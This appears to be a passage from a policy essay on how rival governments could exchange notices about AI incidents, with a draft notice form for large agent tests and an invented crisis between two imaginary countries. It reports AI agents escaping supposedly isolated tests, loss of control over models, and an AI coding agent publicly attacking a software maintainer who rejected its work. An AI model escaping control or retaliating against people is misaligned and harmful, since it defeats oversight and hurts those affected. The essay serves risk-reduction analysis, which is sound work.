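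The trigger for a notification has to be something the developer knows beforehand, such as how many agents will take part. If two governments agreed to announce only the tests that could touch foreign networks, they could miss tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in in July. That test was supposed to be isolated, so its developer would not have announced it. The problem is not limited to one company. In August, the UK AI Security Institute published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists in its references.

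A notice that an AI agent has escaped, and that its actions are not a state attack, would be more valuable than either of these because it would arrive when the other side is already trying to work out who is behind an intrusion. Deciding when to send it would be difficult.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes this definition, but also quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the concept "poorly defined to date". The term technically covers both a chatbot that gets round one of its safeguards and a superintelligent system that resists being shut down. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, looked for a usable definition in the literature on AI, defence, aviation and nuclear safety, and found none. Its *The Loss of Control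 Playbook* (2025) proposes three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm too small to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that people could still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. These degrees would help an investigator, but an officer can't know which one applies in the first hour of an incident.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by borrowing from public health. The World Health Organization's rules include a short list of diseases, such as smallpox, for which a country must report even a single case. The paper proposes a similar list for AI, which includes a developer's loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It leaves intent out of the criteria because officials can rarely establish it at the start, and because countries must report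 an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

An AI notice could help prevent a war without declaring that nobody meant to attack, by giving facts that the other side can check. Missile launch notices work in a similar way. They don't declare peaceful intentions, but leave the officer who receives them to infer those intentions.

The harder obstacle is the embarrassment of telling a rival that a company under the government's jurisdiction has lost control of something, when the two governments are barely speaking. India's silence after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022 suggests that a government might not send the notice. Some governments would still send it if they feared retaliation more than ridicule, which may be why Russia gave notice of its Oreshnik launch, but a rival can't count on receiving it.

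### Releases and training runs

A notice that a company has released a new model would reveal nothing and be almost worthless, because the company announces the release itself. A notice sent a week or two before the release would be more useful, since the other country's banks and utilities could prepare for a model that is good at hacking. But that helps the receiver, and the company would worry about competitors and its share price. If Washington and Beijing exchanged release notices, these would probably be the first notifications to stop in a quarrel.

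Training runs look more promising, because large data centres are at least partly visible from space. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres of that size need cooling equipment large enough to look unusual on the roof or beside the building. At a tenth of the power, the equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The power supply might be hidden too. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements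 About AI Development* (2025), estimate that 100,000 such chips draw about 130 megawatts, which a reactor of the kind that powers an aircraft carrier might supply in secret.

Finding the building also doesn't reveal what the chips inside are doing. The most encouraging recent result on that problem is in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). When thousands of chips train a model together, they pause computing about once a second to exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power use has no such rhythm when the chips are answering users' questions.

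Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. The program caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Against the best attempt at concealment in the study, it still caught at least 87% from a full day of readings. All the readings were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the program.

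This would make a training notice checkable, but only if the data centre had a meter that its operator couldn't tamper with. A rival would need permission to install equipment on the site, or would have to trust someone who had installed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists inspections and security cameras as possible methods. Such measures are similar to New START's inspections, which were the first part of the treaty that Russia stopped.

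The usual trigger for a training notice, a number of computing operations, is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all existing legal thresholds count the computing used to train a model and ignore the computing it uses afterwards. A developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. In the paper's example, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. A government could therefore honestly report every run above the threshold and still leave out a model that is just as capable.

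Even with a perfect rule for when to report a training run, the sender would have little reason to report it, because the run sets off no alarm that a notice could explain. A rival might fear that a very large run would give its owner a decisive lead, but telling the rival the run's date and size would probably confirm that fear. Training notices could be worth having as part of an agreed limit, where each side restrains itself because the other does. Without such a limit, the notices would probably stop during the first serious dispute.

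### Capability results and stolen weights

Notifications about the results of dangerous-capability tests are the least likely to survive a rupture. Suppose an American developer finds that its new model can break into the control systems of power stations. Notifying Beijing would disclose a military advantage, suggest what Chinese developers should try to copy, and give China a new reason to fear an attack. A useful report would also need many pages on how the developer ran the test.

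Bessent expects the American-Chinese dialogue to include comparing test methods. This reveals much less than comparing results, and scientists could continue it even if officials stopped meeting, but it is not a form of notification.

It is less clear whether notifications about the theft of a model's weights would survive. If criminals stole an American model and used it to attack Chinese hospitals, the US government would be glad it had told China about the theft before the attack. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) identifies theft by non-state groups with strong hacking skills as something that would worry both governments. Gomez and colleagues include the loss of weights in their short list of events to report immediately.

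But the victim often won't know who the thief is, and the rival government is an obvious suspect. If the rival is the thief, it would learn from a notice that the theft had been detected and roughly how long that took. The notice would also reveal that a leading company had failed to protect its most valuable secret. A government might send one if it was confident that criminals were responsible and expected them to attack other countries, but it would be unwise to promise a notice after every theft.

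### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Two American companies faced a real version of this problem in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

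Keeping a way to break encryption secret could be very valuable. According to an Axios report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, the companies told the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, that they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's 2 December advisory, which warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later. American agencies presumably do the same, so a working method could open years of stored Chinese messages. A detailed notice to Beijing would help China protect its own traffic and attack everyone else's. The notice also would not prevent a misreading, because a weakness that no one has used does not cause alarm.

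In effect, though, Washington did warn Beijing. American banks and hospitals depend on the same mathematics as everyone else, and they couldn't all be warned privately. So the agency publicly urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to the post-quantum standards, and eight technology companies urged everyone else to do the same. Any Chinese official could read that a weakness existed and what to do about it, but not how to exploit it.

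Even this revealed where a rival could start looking for the same weakness. Matthew Prince, who heads Cloudflare, one of the eight companies, told readers to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older methods.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries secret within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, wants companies to be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing the research itself. The essay appeared the day before the joint statement, which cites it in support of continued testing. Goldwasser has a stake in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

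Some evidence from China supports this argument. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a study in which Chinese models helped find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards. The study shows that researchers are already using Chinese models to look for such weaknesses. It doesn't show that these models could find what the American companies found, because the standards were experimental designs that nobody relies on yet.

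If Goldwasser is right, the secret loses value every month, so a government gives up less by telling a rival. But it gives up little only once the rival has found the weakness itself or moved to new methods, and by then the notice is useless. Governments will probably keep issuing public warnings that leave out the method, as Washington did in December.

The warnings also caused much confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published a different finding, a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. The government called for urgent action two days later, the same day as a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell to a two-year low, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay,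 2026).

A group of respected cryptographers had set up a body to give calm assessments of such discoveries. Just before Anthropic's publication, the body launched a website and promised a statement. Knodel (2026) observes in *How to Respond Not if but When* that people took the body's existence as a sign of catastrophe, so it added to the rumours it was meant to quiet. The same could happen to an AI hotline that nobody uses until something terrible occurs.

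### A model notice for large agent tests

Exercise notices are the safest choice, but armed forces already know how to write them. Advance notice of large tests of AI agents is the strongest candidate among those that need a new form. It would suit the United States and Russia, whose risk reduction centres may already carry urgent messages about cyber incidents, and it would give the planned American-Chinese channel a use in weeks without incidents.

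In this draft, a government must send a notice before 100 or more AI agents simultaneously attack computer systems or search them for weaknesses. The number 100 is only an illustration. The requirement applies even if the developer believes the test is isolated from the internet. As in the 1988 agreement, the notice must be given at least 24 hours ahead and is valid for four days, but a test that runs past the four days needs a new notice.

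The entries below belong to an imaginary country, Alvia, which is writing to its rival, Borea.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | A-14 |
| Planned start | Monday, 09:00 |
| Expected length | 36 hours |
| Number of agents | 100 to 999 |
| Internet addresses from which traffic could leave the test | A block of 64 addresses that Alvia reserves for tests |
| Contact | Duty officer at the Alvian centre, day and night |

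The form has no fields for the name of the company or the model, what the test measures, or its result. The addresses are the most sensitive entry, because Borea could watch them or try to break in through them. Reserving a block of addresses for tests limits the damage, since they then reveal nothing about the company's other systems. The block works rather like a missile range, because the notice covers only traffic from within it.

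If a test gets out, Alvia sends a second message with four entries: the reference, the time the developer noticed, any other addresses the agents are using, and the time they stopped (or "still running"). The message has no entry for cause or blame.

The paperwork would be manageable. A company that tested all year would need to send about 90 notices, so ten such companies would send about 900, roughly as many as the American centre received from Russia under New START in 2022.

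Those ordinary messages would be useful in themselves. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. If officers on both sides handle several notices a week, they will know the format and each other's voices, and they won't automatically assume that a message at three in the morning means disaster.

National computer emergency teams could substitute while no centre exists. Many of them belong to FIRST, a worldwide association, or to APCERT, its counterpart in the Asia-Pacific region. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership in such networks as one measure of a country's ability to exchange information about AI risks. Engineers in these teams are used to handling network addresses and intrusions. But a large network can expel a member during a rupture, and its staff may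 have no quick way to reach the people who decide whether to retaliate.

### An invented crisis

Alvia and Borea have withdrawn their ambassadors and suspended their talks on AI after two of their warships collided. The notices continue because they are sent under a separate agreement. Alvia sends notice A-14 on Saturday morning. A fault delays the test until Tuesday at 09:00, a time the notice still covers.

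At 02:10 on Wednesday, the night staff at a Borean port find hundreds of coordinated intruders in the computers that run the cranes. Borea's navy is loading supplies at the port. A naval commander assumes Alvia is trying to stop the ships from sailing, and asks for permission to disable an Alvian port in return.

The duty officer at Borea's centre compares the intruders' addresses with the notices on file and finds that they all fall within the block in A-14. At 02:25 the officer calls the Alvian centre, which looks up the company that registered the test and wakes its engineers. The engineers had not noticed anything wrong. They shut the test down at 02:50. Five minutes later Alvia sends the second message, which lists three rented servers that some of the agents had also been using.

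Borea's engineers see the traffic from the block stop at 02:50, as Alvia had told them, and cut off the three servers themselves. The defence minister refuses the commander's request and orders an investigation into what the agents copied.

Borea still can't be sure that nobody in Alvia directed the agents at the port, but it could check two facts within an hour and had someone to call. The advance notice helped Alvia's government just as much, since it would otherwise have spent the night finding out which of its companies was responsible. Even if Alvia's leaders had been too embarrassed to send the second message, Borea could have matched the addresses, because Alvia had shared them before the incident.

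The outcome is worse if the agents first take over computers in a third country and attack the port from there, because the addresses then match nothing on file. Borea's officer could still call and ask whether any of the tests on file had gone wrong, but would have to take Alvia's word for the answer.

### Where the missile analogy breaks

Satellites would reveal an unannounced missile launch but not an internal test of AI agents. Alvia could announce one test in ten, and Borea would discover this only when agents escaped from one of the other nine. That would be fatal to a treaty that limited weapons, but it does less harm here because a government that skips a notice gains no military advantage and loses the notice's protection if the test goes wrong. Skipping a notice would still save some effort and keep a secret, so an honest mistake or a reluctant company could leave large gaps in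 the record, and an escape from an unannounced test might look more suspicious than it does today.

Gomez and colleagues also point out that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early and have the least reason to report it. Any notice between states would therefore need a domestic rule that makes companies register large tests beforehand. The cryptography case suggests this could work, at least in the United States. The companies took their findings to the government, and Constantin relays that Axios compared the National Security Agency's oversight of unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime".

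That works for a few large companies that officials can telephone, but not for someone who downloads a model and runs it on rented machines. Gomez and colleagues tried out their criteria on ten incidents, including one in which an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so no government could have sent a notice about it. As more capable models become available for download, there may be nobody to send a notice for a growing share of incidents.

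AI has no agreed equivalent of a missile launch, and the draft's threshold of 100 agents is a rough substitute. A company could avoid it by splitting a test of 120 agents into two groups of 60. In two years, 100 agents might be a trivial number, or a single agent might be dangerous enough to warrant a notice. The two governments would need to revise the threshold regularly, which is hard to do during a rupture. They could agree in advance on a fixed rule for adjusting it, though the rule might become outdated too. Missile agreements have the same problem to a lesser degree. The 1988 agreement, for example, doesn't cover the Oreshnik.

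Speed is a bigger worry, because agents can spread through a network in minutes, possibly before their developer notices. A missile test takes weeks to prepare, so a day's warning is easy to give. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes it as almost certain that an incident with many copies of a system would cross borders, and lists the lack of international coordination among the gaps in its own response plan. Advance notice helps because the information is already on file when an incident starts. A fixed form would also let a computer compare the addresses within seconds. Decisions about retaliation should stay with people, who can telephone the other side before acting.

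The last objection is that an attacker could use a notice as cover. Borea might relax when it recognises the addresses in A-14, while Alvian intelligence officers copy the navy's sailing plans. Radar would soon expose a false launch notice, but an intruder in a computer network may do all its damage in the time it takes to make a telephone call.

However, an attacker who used the announced addresses would have told the victim exactly what to block, and most spies would prefer to stay anonymous. The remaining risk depends on what the receiver does with the notice. Borea should cut off the intruders as quickly and investigate as thoroughly as it would without a notice, and let the notice delay only its counterattack.
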